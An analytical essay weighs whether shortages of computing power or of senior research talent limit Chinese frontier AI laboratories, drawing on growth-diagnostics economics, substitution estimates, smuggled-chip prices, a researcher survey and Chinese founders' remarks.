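# Whether Researcher Talent or Access to Computing Power Limits China's Frontier AI Progress

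## The question and how a binding constraint can be recognised

The strongest AI models come from a handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI follow some months behind. The model lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it, and people who study the two countries disagree about its cause. Some blame a shortage of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Others think China has too few able researchers and engineers overall, or too few senior ones who can open new lines of research. The US government licenses chip exports, and its immigration rules affect where researchers can work, so misjudging the cause of the lag would lead it to focus on the wrong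 policy.

### What a frontier laboratory needs

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time. Building one requires compute, researchers, data and the money to pay for all three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats labour, data and several uses of compute as distinct inputs, any of which can become the bottleneck.

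AI companies spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, roughly 70% of it on compute. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Each spent around 60% of its total on compute, while staff accounted for 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. These shares don't show that compute is the limiting factor, though, because they may only mean that chips are expensive.

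Laboratories use compute for experiments, final training runs and answering users. The experiments include testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. The final training run produces the model that the company does release, which then uses more compute each time it answers a user.

Final training runs account for a smaller share of AI companies' compute spending than outsiders tend to assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to compute for experiments. The shares of actual calculation may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to leave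 chips idle more often than final runs do.

Serving users competes with research for the same chips. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that meeting delivery commitments took up the vast majority of his team's compute, according to a translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Alibaba may not be typical, since it runs a large cloud business. In Epoch AI's figures, serving users took about a fifth of MiniMax's compute spending and only a twentieth of Z.ai's.

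### Three answers

The case for compute as the main limit rests on scale. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that China needs enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, and that this matters more than the national total. Harithas thought China could manage this for a while with smuggled chips, weaker chips designed for the Chinese market and domestic ones, but not once a single frontier model takes millions of chips. On this view, compute might constrain China only slightly today but much more in a few years. Lin's comparison of the two countries also supports this case, since US compute may be ten to a hundred times China's and American laboratories put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research.

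People who stress talent depth, meaning the number and quality of researchers and engineers able to do frontier work, reply that people must still choose experiments, decide which results to trust, and keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing halfway. Much of this skill comes from experience. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said at the same conference that OpenAI had begun this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese laboratories in 2023, and that shared understanding takes time to build. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, acknowledged a gap in research between China and the United States, above all in company laboratories. The obvious objection is that China has so many researchers. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers represented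 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. But conference papers are weak evidence of the ability to build a frontier model.

Someone can accept that China has plenty of talent and still think that people are the problem. Senior research leadership means the few people who choose a laboratory's directions and can direct work at frontier scale. Yao said that China has an enormous number of very strong people who will quickly reproduce and improve a method once somebody has shown that it works, but perhaps too few who will take very risky bets or break with the current paradigm. Yao attributed this to culture and the economic and business environment, and also named chip manufacturing as a bottleneck. Few of the people closest to the work hold any of the three positions in a pure form.

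US export controls require a licence to supply certain technology to Chinese users. Since October 2022 they have covered advanced AI chips and the advanced tools used to make them. Chinese chip factories also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they make their best chips on older equipment, at higher cost and with more defects. The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and gives contract chipmakers fewer ways to show that a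 chip falls outside the controls. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

### What makes a constraint binding

All sides can agree that compute, talent and leadership matter. What they dispute is which of them binds, and that term has a fairly exact meaning in development economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, asked what a poor country should reform first when it cannot reform everything. They wrote the effect on welfare of a small change in one distortion, such as a tax, as

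du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is the welfare of the average person and τⱼ is the size of distortion j. The multiplier λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking that distortion slightly. The sum covers the knock-on effects in other distorted markets, where an activity's value to society (μˢ) differs from its value to the people doing it (μᵖ). Since hardly anyone can work out these effects in advance, the three economists advise governments to target the distortion with the largest λ.

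The constraint with the largest τ does not necessarily have the largest λ. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms see nothing worth investing in. Similarly, the gap in chips between the United States and China is a τ, however wide it is, but the argument is about λ, which here is how much faster Chinese models would improve with somewhat more compute.

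A laboratory's binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most, with the other inputs held fixed. In a hypothetical laboratory, every experiment needs one researcher for a week and a fixed block of chip time. The laboratory has enough researchers for 100 experiments a week but enough chips for only 40. Hiring 50 more researchers would not let it run more experiments, but adding chips would. Compute is therefore the binding constraint, even though researchers are still indispensable and good ones may be rare. If the laboratory then triples its chips, it has enough for 120 experiments a week but can staff only 100, so researchers become the binding constraint.

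Real research is less rigid. A good researcher may learn as much from a smaller experiment, so talent can replace some compute. How much it can replace is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that the two inputs replace each other easily in one version of their model and poorly in another.

### Four tests

Nobody can observe λ directly. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the theory into a practical method. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) draws on that method for four signs that an input is a binding constraint.

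The first sign of a binding constraint is a high shadow price, which is the extra output that one more unit of the input would bring. Market prices help to estimate it only where markets work. Santos and Hani give the example of credit. When a government caps interest rates and banks ration their loans, the posted rate does not show how badly firms want to borrow. An export ban is also a form of rationing, so the list price of a chip that a Chinese laboratory cannot legally buy is a poor measure of the chip's worth to that laboratory.

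Pay can be more informative, as Santos and Hani show for Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico. If skills were what the state lacked most, employers should have been bidding up the pay of skilled workers. Workers in Chiapas had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker in 2010, but they also earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in the country with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. The poorer quality of local schools did not account for the difference. For AI, the evidence on this test comes from economic models of research output, from chip rents and from researchers' pay.

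If an input is the binding constraint, a change in its supply should also change the outcome. For compute, this can be tested by comparing abrupt shifts in US chip policy with measured compute and the model lag. For senior researchers, the test is what happens when laboratory leadership changes. The effects of losing access to new chips may be delayed, because a laboratory keeps the chips it already has and its next model may be months away. Early reactions are limited evidence. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, report that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays after the November rule, but these warnings are forecasts, and companies hurt by a rule have reasons to complain about it.

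Efforts to get round a shortage can also show that a constraint is binding. Chan lists four ways Chinese laboratories have probably stayed close to American ones: more efficient models, smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Smuggling is the strongest evidence of a shortage, since it is risky and a laboratory with enough chips would have no reason to try it. Efficiency is ambiguous evidence because American laboratories pursue it too, and Chan claims only that it is more central in China. For talent, the equivalent would be costly efforts to bring experienced people home from abroad. Those should show up in career records, which researchers' and founders' own accounts could supplement.

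Santos and Hani call the last test "camels and hippos", because one expects to find camels in a desert, since they need little water, but no hippos. Similarly, if compute is the binding constraint, Chinese companies should do best in work that needs little compute and worst in work that needs a lot. The evidence is where Chinese models keep up and where they fall behind, but this pattern has more than one possible cause. Chan finds Chinese industry strong in efficient models, wide adoption and robotics, and attributes that partly to limited compute and capital and partly to the Chinese government's priorities.

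Running these tests on compute alone would be a mistake. Santos and Hani insist that an input binds only when it is scarcer than the inputs used with it. High chip prices are therefore weak evidence that compute is the constraint if laboratories are bidding just as hard for a few experienced researchers.

### Two confusions to avoid

Compute can be the binding constraint even when export controls are not the reason it is scarce. A laboratory may be short of chips because the controls stop it from buying them or because it cannot afford them, and Chan gives both reasons, especially for start-ups. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese companies in the field, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. MiniMax's total expenses for the first nine months of 2025 were $314 million. If the controls were lifted, Alibaba could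 order more Nvidia chips at once, but a start-up without cash would go on renting whatever it rents now. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since investors may hesitate to fund a laboratory that cannot legally obtain the best hardware. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco treat finding the cause of a constraint as a separate step, taken after the constraint itself has been identified.

The answer may also depend on whether a laboratory is catching up or leading. Denain and Wu point out that many research directions look plausible at the frontier, and a company has to pay for experiments to find out which ones work. A follower can skip many of the failures by reading the papers, studying the leader's model or training on its outputs. It should therefore need less research compute for the same result and spend a larger share of its development budget on final training runs. MiniMax's share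 of 22.6%, against OpenAI's 9.6%, fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% hardly does, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Three companies are also too few to settle the matter.

Yao made the same distinction from experience. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, is hard, but others have shown that it can be done, so a Chinese team can expect to work it out within months. People hesitate over problems that nobody has yet solved, such as how to give a model long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. A country could therefore have all the talent it needs to reproduce known advances without having what it needs to make new ones.

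But leading the field takes spare compute as well as a willingness to take risks, and it is hard to tell from outside which one a team lacks. A team that is using its chips to serve customers will stick to safe projects however bold its leaders are. Tang made a similar point at the conference, saying that Lin was still tied up with delivery work and that people willing to take risks needed more time for real innovation. With more chips, such a team might do bolder research or only more of the same, and it takes evidence from several of the tests to tell which.

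## What economic models and market prices imply

Under export controls, the benefit China gets from its large supply of researchers depends on how well they can make up for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate for AI research.

### How compute and labour combine

Whitfill and Wu begin with the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, A, and assume that it improves at the speed

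dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^p

K is research compute, L is labour, and F is the research effort the two produce together. θ is the laboratory's general productivity, φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and p, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Compute and labour combine as follows:

F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

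Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory with few chips can compensate with more researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output, to the point that at σ = 0 a surplus of the other adds nothing.

Nobody can observe F, but σ should show up in what laboratories buy. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will add chips and people until the last dollar spent on each brings the same amount of research. With the formula above, that means

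ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage and r the rental price of compute. When labour becomes 1% dearer relative to compute, the laboratory should use about σ% more compute per employee. Estimating σ therefore takes only quantities and prices.

### Two estimates that disagree

The data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that the two are strong substitutes.

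But a given amount of compute may buy less useful research as models grow, because some ideas need testing at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x K/T

T is the compute the laboratory uses to train its models, and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller tests. A laboratory whose research compute equals its training compute can run one full-size experiment, or a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size if those are just as informative. This version adds training compute to the regression, and σ drops to −0.10. A negative σ is not possible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

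The same purchases can support both results because one version uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages and its share of spending rose, as one would expect if laboratories were substituting it for researchers. A frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages because models grew so fast, yet its share of spending also rose, which usually means buyers have no good replacement. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. They trust the baseline data more, but note that adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the baseline were right.

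The worst weakness is the measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent around nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs that year.

A constant error in the assumed ratio would do little harm because the constant term would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would do a lot, especially to the second version. That version is supposed to study the number of frontier experiments, which a fixed ratio holds constant. The fixed ratio also puts nearly the same series on both sides of the regression, because research compute is then training compute divided by three. That leaves the estimate of σ dependent only on whether headcount moved with relative prices, holding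 training compute constant. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but this is hardly reassuring because the fixed ratio builds in so much of the fit.

The other data are also rough. Headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the sample and method. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89, which implies that the inputs are complements, under a different calculation of compute prices. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

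Both estimates are also hard to apply to China because the method assumes that a laboratory can get as much compute as it wants at the going rental price. DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the data, appears only for 2023 and 2024, when it was working under export controls. If those controls limit how many chips a company can get, its compute per employee partly reflects that limit and is no longer a reliable measure of how well people can replace chips.

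*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven others, calls the result inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option it suggests is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking managers in Beijing and Hangzhou this question would be close to asking them directly whether talent or compute limits their progress.

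Other economists mostly assume that researchers and computing power are complements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that models of AI-driven growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and adopts 0.61 with a range from 0 to 0.83. These values are based on studies of how machines replace workers across the economy, so they are weak evidence about AI laboratories. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied AI research directly, using 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimate that a competitive firm doing this kind of research would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research. That suggests a large γ, which is compatible with any σ.

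Work by Gundlach and colleagues, summarised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives somewhat better support for the view that compute and researchers are complements. They estimate that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for models at frontier scale. If many improvements help only large models, a laboratory without the compute to train such models gains less from good ideas, including its own. This evidence concerns compute for training more than compute for experiments, but it makes σ = 2.58 hard to accept for a laboratory trying to match the frontier.

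### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the stakes. Suppose a laboratory has the same labour as a rival but one twentieth of its research compute, which is within the ten-to-hundredfold range that Lin Junyang gave for the two countries. Compute and labour have equal weights (γ = 0.5), and the rival's research effort is set to 1. The middle row uses the estimate based on Whitfill and Wu's alternative compute prices.

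| σ | Laboratory's research effort | Gain from doubling compute | Gain from doubling labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.41 | 12% | 85% |
| 0.89 | 0.20 | 49% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 91% | 2% |

Suppose researchers and compute have equal weights, and σ measures how easily one can substitute for the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory short of compute gains most from hiring more researchers, because people do most of its research. If σ is below 1, it gains most from more compute, because its researchers already have too little to work with. At σ = 2.58, the laboratory could match its rival's research effort by employing about 2.7 times as many researchers. At σ = 0.5, no number of researchers would raise its effort above a tenth of the rival's.

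But doubling the laboratory's compute would close only a small part of its twentyfold gap with its rival. Even at σ = 2.58, matching the rival's compute would raise the laboratory's research effort from 0.41 to 1, a larger gain than it would get from doubling its staff. Export controls could therefore reduce research effort substantially even if talent is formally the binding constraint. These figures are all for research effort, and progress in algorithms would respond less than proportionally if researchers duplicate each other's work.

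Complementarity also constrains a laboratory more if it insists on matching American models in scale than if it settles for being good at a smaller size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, T is the laboratory's own training compute. A Chinese laboratory with a twentieth of its American rival's research compute and a twentieth of its training compute could run just as many full-size experiments, because its full-size model would take a twentieth of the compute to train. That model would, however, be less capable.

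None of this can test the idea that China lacks senior research leadership, because L measures labour as if all employees were alike. Tadepalli points out the strange implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. One could instead treat good leadership as a higher θ, since it makes everyone else's work more productive. But Whitfill and Wu's regressions remove lasting productivity differences between firms, which is sensible for estimating σ, and a test of leadership would need those differences.

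### When AI systems do the research

So far labour has meant people. Whitfill and Wu also consider an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher, in which case

L = H + A K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for running AI models, and c is the compute needed to run one artificial researcher at the starting quality of algorithms. Compute now contributes to research effort both by running experiments and by supplying labour. A country short of chips would then be short of researchers too, however many its universities trained.

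AI systems already do part of this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several figures from American laboratories. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which the paper considers very likely too high. In Anthropic's comparison with human researchers, its Mythos Preview model made the better research decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies are likely to overstate how good their own products are, but a company that moves scarce chips from experiments to running AI coders presumably thinks the coders are worth the computing power.

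METR, an outside evaluation group, measures the same trend with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. This calculation surely simplifies real progress, because it assumes that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's test tasks, and that a model can do every task below its horizon and none above it.

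In Tadepalli's model, a lead in compute matters more as AI becomes able to do more of the research. Suppose two laboratories have the same number of human researchers and σ is 0.61. The first has enough compute to run AI labour equivalent to its human staff, and the second has twenty times as much compute. When AI can do half of all research tasks, the second laboratory has about 2.4 times the research capacity of the first. When AI can do nine tenths of them, it has about ten times as much. These numbers are only illustrative.

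Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can increase research capacity. In the same model, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute for running it raises research capacity to no more than about six times what people could do alone. If the remaining tasks are the ones senior researchers do, such as choosing which research direction to pursue, automation would make leadership scarcer relative to everything else. The 64% figure is evidence that AI will soon be able to do these tasks too, at least where the decisions resemble those Anthropic tested.

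Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. Artificial researchers need chips to test their ideas, as human ones do, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists a shortage of compute for experiments among the main reasons AI might not speed up its own development much. A Chinese laboratory would face that shortage while also needing compute to run the artificial researchers. Chinese laboratories also have weaker models to use as researchers, so their lag in models partly perpetuates itself. Automation therefore strengthens the case that compute is the binding constraint. It does so more for the next few years than for the years Whitfill and Wu studied, for which they could reasonably assume that AI did none of the research.

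### What Chinese buyers pay for chips

Prices provide a check that doesn't require knowing σ. The usual benchmark is a server containing eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard based on four industry sources, put the Chinese price at about 4 million yuan in late 2025, when the same server cost around $500,000 in the United States. That was a premium of some 15%. The Chinese price then rose to about 7 million yuan ($1 million), compared with $550,000 in the United States.

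The gap between Chinese and American prices kept widening. Traders in Shenzhen quoted 5.5 to 7 million yuan for a B300 server in April 2026, more than 15 million in September and more than 17 million (about $2.5 million) on 10 October, according to *倒卖B300* in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). On 26 November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American level. The US rule on remote access cannot explain most of this rise, because the price had already reached $2.8 million by 9 November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

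Older chips also became more expensive. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, found that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were converting gaming cards for AI work. This is perhaps better evidence of scarcity than the B300 price, because chips normally lose value as newer ones appear and prestige doesn't explain demand for an A100 in 2026.

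The premium has not always existed. During the Biden administration, when controls were already in place, GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* relayed a Financial Times report that restricted Nvidia chips were cheaper to access in China than in the United States. Having controls in place therefore does not by itself create scarcity. The sources in The Standard's report say the sharp rise began with a crackdown on smuggling, particularly the March 2026 prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro.

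Some of a fivefold premium covers middlemen's margins and the buyer's risks rather than the value of the computing. The buyer may face US sanctions, and Nvidia doesn't service diverted machines. Many of the figures are also quotes rather than completed sales. Caijing's report follows a broker who spent about two months looking for B300s without closing a deal. One seller would release a single server only to a buyer who ordered eight more for later delivery, and some supposed customers turned out to be frauds. Prices among speculators can be much higher than what a laboratory would pay.

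Reports of supply conflict as well. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) described thousands of B300s reportedly going on sale after the November rule. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) summarised a South China Morning Post report that gave a price of $3 million but also quoted a Shenzhen reseller saying B300 servers had sold out. Serious buyers do exist. *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (ETO, 2026), a digest of Chinese-language news, notes a June report that large Chinese technology companies were increasingly buying B300s without middlemen.

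Rents are a better guide than purchase prices because a renter does not have to own smuggled equipment, and rents have moved much less. According to 方, the rent for a B300 in China rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, while the American rent fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that data centres elsewhere in Asia were meanwhile looking for American customers. The rule therefore seems to have split the market in two, with chips scarcer in China.

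The level of Chinese rents is more puzzling. Reuters put them at up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract when a server sold for 7 million yuan. If that rent covered a full server, the price was a little under $5 per chip per hour, less than Americans paid in October. The comparison is loose because the dates differ and the contract lengths probably do too. Still, it is a reason not to assume that using a server carries the same premium as buying one.

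Chip prices also reflect demand for every use of chips, not only research. In the spring, Chinese companies wanted B300s largely to serve customers. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of worldwide AI usage, measured in the units of text that models process, rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, The Standard reports. A company can move chips between serving users and research, so a high price does indicate how much revenue it gives up by running experiments. But the shadow price that matters here would be measured in model progress.

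The Chinese premium is good evidence that compute is scarce in China, but almost no evidence on whether researchers can make up for the shortage. In the worked example, one more chip adds about 3.6 times as much research at the laboratory short of compute as at its rival if σ is 0.5, about 4.5 times as much if σ is 1, and about 2.3 times as much if σ is 2.58. If both laboratories value research equally, the one short of compute should outbid its rival in all three cases. Because the ratio rises and then falls as σ increases, a larger premium doesn't consistently indicate either a higher or a lower σ.

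### What laboratories pay researchers

Researchers' pay would be better evidence of how easily researchers can substitute for chips. In the same example, adding one researcher to the laboratory short of compute produces about 71% as much extra research as adding one to its rival if σ is 2.58, but less than 1% as much if σ is 0.5. So if chips and researchers are strong complements, a Chinese laboratory with few chips has little reason to offer ordinary researchers close to American pay. If it does, its managers presumably believe that good researchers can get more out of the chips it has.

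Offers to leading researchers are mostly private, and the pay data in Whitfill and Wu's study cannot replace them. Apart from figures in DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements, they used salaries for mid-level research scientists and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. These estimates therefore include the bonuses and shares a laboratory would use to attract a star only as a fixed multiple of an ordinary salary.

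Company accounts allow a cruder test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that when a firm spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort would rise if the firm had 1% more of that input. In the accounts of the two listed Chinese companies, spending on compute, excluding compute that served users, is about 2.5 times spending on staff at Z.ai and 3.2 times at MiniMax. Read literally, these ratios imply that 1% more compute would raise research effort at these companies by about 2.5 to 3.2 times as much as 1% more staff would.

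That favours compute, and rationing would strengthen the case, because a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants values the last one it bought at more than it paid. But the staff figures include people who do no research, and companies that expect to need chips later may buy them early. The shares also only reflect small changes to what the two companies already have, so they can't show what either would do with ten times the compute or with one exceptional research director.

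Even good data on individual offers would need careful interpretation. When Tencent hires a well-known researcher from Alibaba, the salary reflects how much both companies want that person, but the number of researchers in China doesn't change. A researcher who could work in California will ask for something close to a Californian salary, so top Chinese pay partly reflects American demand. Offers that include start-up shares are hard to value because the shares may end up worth a fortune or nothing. High pay for a few stars and modest pay for everyone else would fit a shortage of senior leaders better than a general shortage of researchers, but it could also result from rich companies competing for famous names.

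## What researchers and Chinese laboratory leaders say

What researchers say is more direct evidence of a laboratory's shortages than prices and pay are. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, made the most systematic attempt to collect such evidence in 2022, when it surveyed AI researchers in the United States. The Chinese evidence is more anecdotal and consists of what a few founders and technical leaders have said in interviews, on panels and at one private meeting whose transcript leaked.

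### The CSET survey

For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) gathered email addresses for 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and for 3,894 people working on AI in industry. They sent the main round of their survey in June 2022 and a small follow-up in July. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, from less than 2% of the addresses, so the sample may not be typical of the field. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29% at companies.

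Each respondent picked the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to research in their field. About 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These figures measure importance more than scarcity, since people in a laboratory with too few chips would rate talent just as highly.

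If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. This question comes closer to measuring the value researchers place on having more of each resource.

Respondents also reported that in the previous two years they had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or researchers, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they were short of compute, and a shortage of researchers was no more common a reason for revising.

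Questions like these can miss a shortage that people have already adapted to. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who does that will never reject a project for lack of compute, even though limited compute has influenced what they work on. A survey of such researchers, "camels" in Santos and Hani's terms, will find little demand for compute.

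Survey respondents who had used more GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on their most demanding project worried more about having enough compute in future and had more often changed plans for lack of it. According to CSET's own report on the survey, they also more often made compute their top budget priority. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive methods may simply choose compute-intensive work.

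Even these heavy users were mostly far from the frontier. Gelles and colleagues merged their top two categories, the higher of which began at 500,000 GPU-hours, because so few respondents had used more than 50,000. A cluster of 20,000 chips, about what DeepSeek reportedly had in 2026, uses 500,000 GPU-hours in 25 hours.

The survey is now dated. It took place in the United States, a few months before ChatGPT came out and before the first export controls on AI chips. Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40% thought it would drive the next decade's. The share who said this of better algorithms rose from 31% for the past decade to 53% for the next. The leading companies have since invested heavily in compute.

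Gelles and colleagues made an exception for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek build. They wrote that compute was already limiting progress on these models, but that this affected only a small minority of researchers. The survey is decent evidence that most American AI researchers in 2022 wanted more colleagues more than they wanted more compute. But because the model lag depends on the small minority, the survey is very weak evidence about what limits a Chinese frontier laboratory in 2026.

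### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has probably influenced this debate more than any other Chinese executive. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the laboratory from the start. In a July 2024 interview, translated from Chinese in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon, because its problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

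This remark concerned DeepSeek. Asked about Chinese companies in general, Liang said they had plenty of capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise very able people for innovation. After ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and big technology companies had thought the gap too wide and turned to applications. The real gap, he said, was between originality and imitation, more than any lag of one or two years. This diagnosis resembles the argument about senior research leadership. It is compatible with his remark about DeepSeek if DeepSeek had learned to organise its researchers and was then limited by chips, while richer companies had yet to organise theirs.

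Liang was relaxed about talent. The team behind DeepSeek's V2 model consisted mostly of new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their courses and people a few years out of university, and none had returned from abroad. When the interviewer mentioned a common belief that the 50 best people in the field might not be working for Chinese companies, Liang granted that they might not be in China but thought DeepSeek could train such people itself.

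V2 offers some support for this confidence. Its main innovation was a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. This reduced attention's memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. The idea came from a young researcher's own interest, and a team then spent months making it work. ChinaTalk comments that a sharp person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms without the years of industry experience that chip manufacturing demands. Yao Shunyu's view that understanding takes time to accumulate suggests that experience matters more than this, though one successful project can't show which view is right for a whole laboratory.

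In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese teams might need twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model design and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data, for a total of four times the compute to reach the same result. If he was right, part of the apparent chip shortage was a shortage of know-how, and better methods could in principle have helped such a laboratory as much as quadrupling its chips.

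### The leaked investor meeting

By 2026 DeepSeek needed money. Its first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang. During the round Liang spoke to investors for about four hours, and in July written versions of the conversation spread across the Chinese internet. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* summarises minutes seen by the business news service Yicai. According to the minutes, Liang said that differences in computing power accounted for all the differences in talent, model capabilities and applications between DeepSeek and the Americans.

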